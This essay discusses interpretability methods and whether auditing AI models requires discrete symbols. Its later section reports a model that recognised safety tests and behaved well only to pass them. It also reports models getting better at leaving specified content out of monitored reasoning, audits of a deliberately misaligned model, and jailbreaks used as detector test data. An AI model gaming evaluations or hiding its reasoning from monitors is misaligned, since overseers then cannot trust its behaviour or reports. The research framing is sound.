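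Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts, and they don't know what mechanism produces the reversals. Asking the question might itself change the role Gemma is playing. Still, the label "factual" fails for their direction, even though it fits general questions almost perfectly. Either the direction changed meaning during the conversation, or it never meant "factual".

### Tools that treat each text token separately

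Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are not well suited to settling this. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examine what an SAE's loss implies about text. The loss is a sum with a separate term for each text token and nothing that links one token to the next. Minimizing such a loss is equivalent to looking for the most probable latents under a prior assumption about them, and a penalty that is a sum corresponds to a probability that is a product:

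*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_T) = *P*(*z*₁) × … × *P*(*z*_T)

Here *z*₁ is the set of latent activations at the first text token, and so on. Multiplying probabilities like this is correct for coin tosses, where earlier results don't affect later ones. The SAE also has the same prior for every text token, which in effect assumes that the first word of a story takes about as many latents to describe as the five-hundredth.

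Neither assumption fits language models. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations for the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variation in the current token's activations. The number of independent ways in which activations vary also grows as a text goes on. If that number reaches the number of latents that an SAE may use at once, an SAE with a low error has to describe some nearly identical activations with different sets of latents. A researcher might mistake this difference in description for a change in what the network represents.

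Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. It reconstructs the activations of Gemma 2 2B about as well as an SAE does. When they applied both methods to stories, the SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word, for example putting occurrences of "and" together. The predictable part grouped tokens by the story event they belonged to.

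Lampinen and colleagues cite this work in support of their warning that SAE latents may not keep their meanings. Dependence between text tokens is related to that problem but distinct from it, because a word can be predictable from earlier text and still keep its meaning. In a story about Harry Potter, the name "Harry" is highly predictable, yet it refers to the same boy throughout. Temporal Feature Analysis also uses the same list of directions at every text token, for both the predictable part and the new part. It drops the assumption that text tokens are independent, but a researcher who labels its directions still has to assume that each label applies everywhere.

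### A rule that stays the same

The best defence of the view that the direction's meaning stays constant is Lormand's reply to Smolensky, applied to Gemma. Perhaps the direction always meant "true according to the role being played". In an ordinary conversation Gemma plays a truthful assistant, so this label and "true" fit the training questions equally well. Opposite day doesn't distinguish the two labels either, because somebody who gives opposite answers for fun still believes the real ones. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in Gemma's beliefs as the explanation, mainly because the scores swing so quickly during the argument.

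The new label would make the direction similar to words like "I" and "here". The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the rule for using such a word, which he called its character, from what the word contributes on a given occasion, which he called its content. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so in a conversation between two people its reference changes with every turn, but we don't say its meaning has changed. "Bank" is different because no single rule covers both rivers and money. Gemma's direction may follow one rule across contexts, like "I", or have separate meanings, like "bank".

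Lormand considers a property like Kaplan's character, which stays the same across contexts and, together with the context, determines what a symbol means, but doubts that this property would itself be a meaning. But people usually say that a learner of English knows what "I" means once they know the rule, so it seems fair to count a constant rule as a kind of constancy. It is less useful than the ordinary kind. Someone who finds an unsigned note that reads "I am hungry" understands every word but doesn't know who is hungry. Similarly, a reader who didn't know which role Gemma was playing would learn little from a high score on Gemma's direction.

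### Playing Darwin

If "true according to the role" were the right label for directions like this in general, they should also reverse when a model plays someone with outdated beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, mainly on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They had it play ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they collected false statements the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

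When given a detailed prompt, Llama answered in keeping with its assigned identity every time. But the scores from a probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled these scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Even after extra training on 300 examples of a persona's answers, the scores for falsehoods that the persona believed had risen by only 0.05. When challenged, the models given this extra training stood by such falsehoods only 14 per cent of the time.

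The role still had a small effect on the scores. For all fifteen personas, scores were higher for falsehoods that the persona would have believed than for those it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for the direction that best separates these two kinds of falsehood. It is almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. In Llama, then, what a persona would endorse and what is true seem to have separate directions, and the truth direction largely keeps its meaning while the model plays a persona.

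These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues, but they make it harder to apply the label "true according to the role" to both. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers that Gemma appeared to give. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. The models, probes and contexts also differ. A prompt that assigns the role of Darwin makes it plain that the model is acting, but in the chakras conversation the model is supposed to be speaking for itself. A better label for Gemma's direction might therefore be "consistent with what the assistant has sincerely maintained in this conversation", though nobody has yet tested this label on anything except the results that suggested it.

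### Changed meaning or wrong label

To find out whether a label was wrong, one needs cases in which the rival labels disagree. Lormand's cup of coffee beans was one. For Gemma, a researcher could write long conversations for three roles and then ask about the shape of the Earth:

| Role | True answer | What the role believes | What the role says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy who must hide that the Earth is round | round | round | flat |
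| A sincere flat-earther | round | flat | flat |
| A flat-earther who pretends to agree with scientists | round | flat | round |

Each column is a different pattern, so the probe's scores can match at most one of them. If the scores follow the same column across many topics and roles that weren't used to choose the label, the direction has a constant meaning and that column gives the right label. If they follow "true" on some topics and "what the role says" on others, and nobody can predict which, the direction is more like the word "bank", whose meaning changes with context.

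A change of meaning should also change how the rest of the network responds to the direction. If the direction that Lampinen and colleagues pushed always meant "yes, according to the role", pushing along it should make "yes" more likely in every role, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. This is the best evidence for a real change, because relabeling what the direction registers does not explain why the later layers respond to it in the opposite way. However, this evidence comes from a different direction than the main results do, and from only one of the two conversations.

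Gemma might still separate true answers from false ones along a different direction. To check, a researcher could fit a new direction after the conversation and compare it with the old one. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures the angle between truth directions with and without added context, and finds consistent changes that depend on the layer. Training can also rotate a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. After this training, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. In such cases, the content "true" may stay the same while the direction that carries it changes.

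A single probe may also combine several directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a hypothesis that truth has a range of directions, some of which apply to many subjects and others to only one. If so, a conversation about chakras could reverse one of the directions in the probe but not the others. The single direction whose meaning was in dispute would then be a product of the probe's training.

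All these tests require researchers to choose a label before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who thinks meanings are constant can answer every failure by adding exceptions to the label, such as "true according to the role, unless the role is Darwin or the model is telling a story." With enough exceptions, some label will fit any set of scores. Someone who thinks meanings vary can likewise explain every failed probe by saying that the meaning changed, and never have to admit that the original label was wrong.

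The rule for "I" avoids this circularity because we can find out who is speaking without first knowing whom "I" refers to. Similarly, if a label mentions a role, the researcher has to determine the role from the transcript before looking at the scores, for instance by asking people who haven't seen the activations. If the only evidence that Gemma has taken on a role is that the direction has reversed, the role doesn't explain the reversal.

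## Networks built to use discrete or named units

An auditor who can't tell whether a direction has changed its meaning or was mislabeled from the start might prefer a network designed to be easier to interpret. Researchers have tried to build such networks in three main ways. Codebook features restrict activations to sums of vectors from a fixed list, concept bottlenecks assign names to units before training, and weight-sparse transformers remove most of the connections so that people can trace the rest.

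### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tried, in effect, to turn activations from coloured sand into poker chips. They took a trained network and inserted codebooks throughout it. A codebook is a list of vectors, or codes, often 10,000 of them. Whenever an activation vector reaches a codebook, the network does the following:

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between the vector and every code.
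2. It picks the *k* most similar codes.
3. It replaces the vector with the sum of those codes.

Suppose the codes are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and *k* is 1. The vector (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with A, 0.32 with B and −0.95 with C, so the network passes on (1, 0). It would also pass on (1, 0) for (3, 1.1) or (30, 10). Each code is either on or off, so small differences in the original vector don't reach the next part of the network and can't affect it. By contrast, an SAE trained after the network leaves the network's activations unchanged.

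An ordinary network works badly with codebooks inside it, so Tamkin and colleagues train it further. The loss combines the usual next-token prediction error with the squared distance between each codebook's input and output. When they trained only the codes and left the rest of a 24-layer language model unchanged, it predicted 31 per cent of tokens correctly instead of 46. The network has to adapt to the codes, so someone reading them is studying the retrained network rather than the original.

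The main experiment used an imaginary machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each of which can move to ten others. A small network read the machine's history one digit at a time and learned to predict what came next. It had only 128 neurons in each layer, yet it developed codes for individual states. These codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. When the researchers swapped the codes for one state with those for another in several layers, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to the other state. Changing only one layer had much less effect.

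Restricting the activations made the network worse at generating legal moves, and allowing more codes at once made it better (the size of the codebook also varied):

| Where the codebooks are | Codes active at once | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and neuron layers | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and neuron layers | 4 | 76.3% |
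| Attention heads and neuron layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and neuron layers | 128 | 95.8% |

The state codes are the clearest, but they come from the network that learned its task least well, with a score of 63.7 per cent.

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to the attention heads of a language model with 410 million weights, with eight codes active in each. Its accuracy at predicting tokens fell from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million weights. Even with a fast search method, models of this size generated text at about half the usual speed. The codes affect what a model writes. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, switching on eight codes associated with dragons raised the share of stories that mention a dragon from 2.5 to 65 per cent.

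A definite code doesn't always have an obvious meaning. In the story model, a code for fighting could be active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. In the state machine, several states sometimes shared a code, especially in later layers, and these states tended to have similar next moves. For Haugeland, tokens that the rules treat alike belong to one type, so it may be right for a network to merge two states once only their next moves matter. The label "state 42" is then wrong for the shared code, and "a state that probably leads to these moves" is better.

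Recent papers use codebooks more sparingly. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns one from a language model's activations without changing the model, much as an SAE does. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns a model's written reasoning into a sequence of codes, which a decoder can turn back into readable text. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) explains why codes appeal to auditors. Giving two video clips the same code amounts to claiming that they are alike in some respect, and a statistical test can refute that claim. The code assigns the clips to a type, but an auditor must still find out what they have in common to know what the code means.

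### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose before training what each unit in one layer will stand for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one on knee X-rays that radiologists had rated for the overall severity of arthritis and for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The first part of the network, *g*, predicts the ten concepts from the X-ray *x*, with one unit for each. The second part, *f*, predicts the severity from those ten units alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

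They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent. *f* learns from the radiologists' concept ratings, and *g* learns separately to predict those ratings.
- Sequential. *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions.
- Joint. Both learn together, and training minimizes the error in severity plus λ times the error in the concepts.

They also trained networks to identify 200 species of bird by way of 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The errors were as follows:

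| Training | Knees (error on a scale from 0 to 3) | Birds (share misidentified) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. Joint training, which lets the network adjust the concepts to suit the task, recovered most of the loss.

These networks are attractive mainly because a person can correct their units. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that unit and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true ratings. Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error for knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But a joint model with a very small λ became slightly worse when it received the true ratings, which should have helped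 if its units had stood only for their concepts.

### What else a named unit carries

The explanation is concept leakage, in which a unit named for one concept also carries other information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both units was therefore always "no". They then trained a second network to judge from these two units alone whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

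The units can do this because they produce probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is a 4" unit might output 0.03 for the 9 and 0.0001 for the 0. A person reads both as "no", but the second network can use the difference. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. Here it is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The units were not trained to carry this information, since their training ended before the second network existed.

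Joint training does encourage it, as another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments shows. Three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* are each positive or negative at random, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. The network has a unit for "*x* is positive" and a unit for "*y* is positive", but none for *z*:

| *x* positive | *y* positive | At least two positive? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
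| yes | no | only if *z* is positive |
| no | yes | only if *z* is positive |
| no | no | no |

The true concepts therefore do not determine the answer in half the cases. Mahinpei and colleagues scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. A network that received the true concepts scored 0.875, the best possible without *z*. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so information about *z* must have come through the other two units.

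To see how it could, suppose that the unit for *x* produces these values:

| | *z* positive | *z* negative |
|---|---|---|
| *x* positive | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| *x* negative | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Reading values above 0.5 as "yes" gives the right answer about *x* every time, so the unit passes every test of its label, but it still carries information about *z*. With these values, a case with positive *z* would outrank one with negative *z* three times in four. Consistent with this, Mahinpei and colleagues found that each of the two units predicted *z* with a score of about 0.75. Adding a third unit without a label didn't solve the problem, because that unit didn't consistently encode *z* and sometimes carried information about *x* and *y* as well.

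An obvious remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before the rest of the network reads it, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this ad hoc. A rounded unit that is always right can't leak, because its value depends only on the concept. But units make mistakes, and those mistakes can carry information. If "is a 4" rounds to "yes" for many 9s and no 8s, a "yes" is evidence of an odd digit. Mahinpei and colleagues add that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image. A network can therefore succeed at its task using concepts that have no sensible connection to it.

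Preventing leakage can also reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it was without *z*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that the drop can be substantial if the prediction has to rely on the bottleneck alone. This casts some doubt on the good results for birds, since joint training may have recovered accuracy partly by letting the units carry more information than their names suggest.

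Later work has made concepts easier to obtain. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) builds named units into language models and can train them on more than 500,000 texts without using a large language model such as GPT-4 to label the concepts. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, do use language models to label the concepts, but measure each label's uncertainty and account for it in training. In *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a hierarchy of concepts emerges during training, so nobody has to specify it.

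A bottleneck is harder to use in a model that writes freely, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. A designer can let some information bypass the named units, but Koh and colleagues note that nobody can then cleanly change a single concept. The bypass may still carry that concept's old value.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, left the meanings of units open and restricted the connections between them. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. With so few connections,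 a model can't easily spread a concept over many units.

Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the model by searching for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit held at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

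The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one unit is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the place where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit determines whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The interpretation of the circuit therefore correctly predicted the model's behavior, which is the kind of evidence Haugeland's account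 requires. However, the circuit depends on the strength of the signal, which varies by degree, rather than on discrete units.

To find out how many units need intermediate values, Gao and colleagues forced every unit in a circuit to take one of only two values. The circuits often still worked, though the results were noisy. Unexpectedly, among models of the same size, those with more connections were less impaired by this restriction. Using fewer connections therefore seems to make the activations less digital. Gao and colleagues also considered a requirement much like interchangeability, namely that any two values of a unit that supposedly have the same meaning can replace each other. Their models met it on some tasks but not in general.

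Weight-sparse models need far more computation than the other designs, 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of the same ability. This is partly because computer chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers rather than a few scattered ones. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will probably never match the best ordinary ones. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says that having to train a special model is a downside, but that they accept it because it makes the circuits so clean.

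### Are the small circuits real?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. By pruning, Drori found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

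Pruning away the rest of the model could also change a unit's meaning. One unit was negative for women's names in the pruned circuit but positive for men's names in the full model. In another test, the right pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Pruning often found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training, but a label inferred from a pruned circuit may still be false of the full model.

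In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study the full model rather than a pruned one. They remove a single weight, see which predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text. The weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies undoes at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25 per cent. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights reliably passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 10 per cent in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

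One of the weights that passed matters at the words "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that seems just to detect numbers has separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits. These results support the claim that sparse training itself makes a difference, though most of the nonzero weights still failed. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. In Haugeland's terms, a weight is part of the machinery that manipulates tokens rather than a token itself.

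### The designs against the five conditions

| Condition | Codebook features | Concept bottlenecks | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite type | Yes, at each codebook | Only with rounded units | For some units; others work by degree |
| Interchangeability | Yes, at each codebook | Only with rounded units | On some tasks |
| Composition | Codes add up, but a sum has no order | No; the units are like warning lights on a dashboard | Little direct evidence |
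| Systematic interpretation | Labels for selected codes | Yes, if nothing leaks | For a few small circuits |
| Constancy | For many codes in a small network | A name doesn't guarantee it | For some units across all the training text |

Weight-sparse transformers show a hint of composition. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a piece of text. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program gives it a value, and a later head uses the name to retrieve the type. Together, the two heads bind a name to a value, much as an ordinary program does, but Gao and colleagues consider the circuit only partly interpretable.

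### From one layer to the next

A network with definite tokens at one point may still treat them as continuous quantities a step later. Computer chips face a similar problem, because their voltages always vary a little. They remain digital because each component turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clear 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. Codebooks do the same for vectors. The network can do ordinary arithmetic between codebooks and still be digital, as long as the result depends only on which codes were active.

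In a language model with codebooks, that is only partly true. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later parts read. A codebook makes a single contribution definite, but not the total. In the model with 410 million weights, only the attention heads had codebooks, so the neurons could still add any vector to the total.

Even if every code made a definite contribution, the rules for combining those contributions would be hard to state. For a single attention head, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose eight codes from 10,000. Algebra avoids this problem because each part of a formula contributes in the same way wherever it appears, but nobody has shown that codes do this. Switching on the dragon codes often makes dragons appear in the output, but this doesn't establish what each of those codes does in combination with any seven others.

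A bottleneck of rounded concepts has the clearest boundary, since everything after it depends only on the named units, but it does not clarify the computation before it. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced the units back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. So a unit may be definite, accurate and correctly named, and still be computed from the wrong parts of the input.

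Weight-sparse transformers have the opposite strength, because a person can follow the steps between layers even when the quantities passed along them are not definite. Putting codebooks into a model with few connections would combine the designs, but it might lose more accuracy than either restriction does alone, because two-valued units worked less well in Gao and colleagues' models when the models had fewer connections.

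## Whether auditing requires symbols

Engineers can give a network more definite units, but so far this has reduced accuracy or speed, or required more computation. The trade-off is worthwhile only if auditors need such units to do their work. The claim that interpretability requires symbols can mean that a method works only if the network contains symbols, that an explanation must use terms with stable meanings, or that engineers must build networks out of symbols.

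Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. A weather forecaster explains a storm in words and numerals, which are symbols, but that doesn't mean the air contains symbols. Likewise, an audit report in plain English could be true of a network whose parts are nothing like words.

### An argument for building with symbols

The demand on construction would cost the most, so it needs the best argument. One can put the case in four premises:

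1. An audit needs units inside the system that the auditor can reliably identify.
2. Those units must keep their meaning from the texts used to label them to the cases under audit.
3. Only symbols meet both needs.
4. Powerful systems must be auditable.

It follows that powerful systems must contain symbols, but not quite that engineers have to build them in, because training might produce them anyway. GPT-OSS seems to have learned approximate symbols for a few narrow tasks. But nobody has found them outside those tasks, so an auditor can't rely on them, and the argument is worth considering.

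### Probes without a list of parts

Some audits do not involve examining a model's internals. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If a model that runs commands on a computer deletes files it had no permission to touch, auditors can detect this from the record of its commands without finding a unit in the network that represents "delete".

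Sometimes observing behaviour is not enough to audit a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. An Anthropic team then subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

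The auditors needed access to the model's internals here, but the direction they removed did not have to be a symbol. Removing it only had to make the model behave more as it would outside a test. Šekrst and Geld ask whether such directions mean "I am being tested" or "this prompt looks artificial", but the answer matters less for this use, since removing either should make the test more realistic. A bigger worry is that subtracting any vector might disrupt the model and cause bad behaviour by itself. An auditor can check this by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length.

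In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison between a continuous reading and something more like a list of symbols, using both to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if the wording got the model to give it. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, which are text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. They trained their detectors on some of these tricks and kept others for the test.

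A linear probe, which can use every activation, was nearly perfect, even on tricks that were not in its training data. A detector that used a single latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could not correctly classify even the training examples. One that combined about 20 latents could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

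The team expected the SAE to do better, because a detector made from a few clean concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns. It didn't, and they leave open why. Perhaps Gemma has no single unit for harmful intent and the probe adds up traces of many things, or perhaps the unit exists and the SAE missed it. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the real activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. The probe can be used to catch harmful prompts under either explanation.

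The SAE did help the team in one way, by revealing that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor data.

Probes are limited because someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. An auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden objective without knowing what the objective is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on this kind of problem by having automated auditors investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The auditors with NLAs did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

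An NLA turns a whole activation vector into English without dividing it into units, so *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the NLA may invent the thoughts the auditor wants to monitor. This is a fair criticism of NLAs as explanations, but it matters less when they are used as a source of leads, which an auditor can check in other ways, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. The researchers had planted the flaw, so they could also tell whether an auditor had found it. A flaw that arises by accident may be harder to find.

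So the first premise is too strong. An audit needs something the auditor can measure reliably, but this can be a weighted sum of every activation in a layer. It also doesn't need a unique list of parts, which matters because two SAEs trained on the same data often give different lists.

### How far a meaning has to reach

The premise about constant meanings is closer to the truth. A reading is dangerous if its meaning changes without the auditor noticing, and Gemma's "factual" direction, which reversed during a conversation about chakras, shows that this can happen. But Haugeland's condition covers every occurrence of a type, and a probe for harmful intent only has to keep its meaning across the prompts that people will actually send.

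Nobody knows in advance what users will send. DeepMind's test on new jailbreaks is evidence about the range of inputs over which the probe keeps its meaning, but users who want to escape detection will look for jailbreaks outside that range. Discrete units would not solve this, because a token that is always definitely on or off can still mean one thing in the tested cases and another in the untested ones. An auditor would have to test it in the same way.

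### Thermostats and wishful names

The case for symbols therefore depends mainly on the premise that only they meet both needs. A thermostat is a counterexample. Chalmers suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as, for example, 60 degrees and has a temperature of 70 as its goal. Suppose it measures temperature with a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip fails the condition of definite type, because it could always bend a little more or a little less. But an engineer can read it to within half a degree, and the same curve means the same temperature every day. She can also check that the furnace comes on whenever the reading is below the target. These checks would be a good audit of the thermostat, even though the only symbols involved are the numerals printed on the dial.

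An auditor working from approximate readings lacks the exactness of Haugeland's poker chips. She might lose track of a computation over a hundred steps, whereas with digital tokens she could follow every step exactly. Symbols would therefore improve some audits, especially those that trace a long calculation.

Definite tokens also don't guarantee that anyone understands them. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that these are names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which programmers gave to parts of their programs without evidence that the parts did what the names implied. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists this as one of three mistakes that McDermott's paper attacks, and notes that Haugeland included the paper in his 1981 collection *Mind Design*.

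A computer runs a routine the same way whether it is called UNDERSTAND or X17. The name is evidence of what the programmer hoped the routine would do, but finding out what it does requires studying the code. This was a problem even with programs that people wrote by hand, in tokens as definite as chess pieces.

A supporter of symbols can reply that a name is not an interpretation. By the five conditions, a token counts as a symbol only if the system makes sense when we read it that way, and UNDERSTAND fails this test. That is correct, but the auditor can't rely on a symbol until someone has carried out the test, which takes much the same work as it would for a neuron.

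### The same five nodes, twice

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, turns this into a general argument. His example is a small causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks easy to interpret, but the same mathematics could describe something quite different:

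| Place in the model | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start | season | season |
| First cause | sprinkler | room temperature |
| Second cause | rain | exercise |
| Joint effect | wet pavement | quality of sleep |
| Final effect | slippery pavement | productivity the next day |

One could also replace all the labels with random strings. The program would work as before, but the model would no longer look easy to interpret.

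Wentworth accepts that such a model is not meant to connect labels to the world, but he argues that interpretability is about making this connection. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees, a researcher would have to ignore the label and work out what the node responds to, exactly as with a neuron. Wentworth even thinks it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled neuron for one they understand.

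One reviewer replied that size matters. If a problem takes 5 unlabelled nodes in a causal model and 5,000 in a neural network, the causal model is easier to interpret, but if it takes a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The reviewer thought Wentworth's title was too strong and would have preferred the claim that logical systems can be inscrutable messes too.

Another reply is that knowing what the parts stand for is only half of interpretability, and the other half is knowing how they produce the output. One can trace any decision in a decision tree back through the branches without knowing what the labels refer to. Discovering that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a large causal model would be enormous progress, even if no one yet knew what most of the model's nodes stood for. An engineer who uses the causal model directly already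 has this knowledge. Wentworth thought this a decent argument and accepted at least part of it.

Others pointed out that the labels in a hand-built system are not arbitrary, because its designers chose each part to represent something. Wentworth answered that variables in ordinary programs drift from what they are supposed to represent, and that many common bugs are examples of this. The named units in concept bottleneck models drift similarly when information leaks into them.

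The replies show that symbolic systems are often easier to audit. But the advantages they mention come from those systems being small, having a human designer and using a known procedure. A system that learned billions of discrete nodes from data would keep only the known procedure.

### Reasoning in public words

Many language models already use symbols when they write out their reasoning before answering. The text tokens have perfectly definite types, and the words have public meanings. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see a rare opportunity here, because people can read the reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. They also describe this monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions will affect it.

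The opportunity seems to be shrinking. In May 2026, UK AISI judged in *Loss of Oversight* that existing techniques largely worked well on the systems of the time. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One test in the study measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. Difficulty is measured by how long the problem would take a student who does well in mathematics competitions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their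 written reasoning when researchers told them to, although this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't establish how often models do this without being told to.

Lindsey (2026) reports the same change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is described as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

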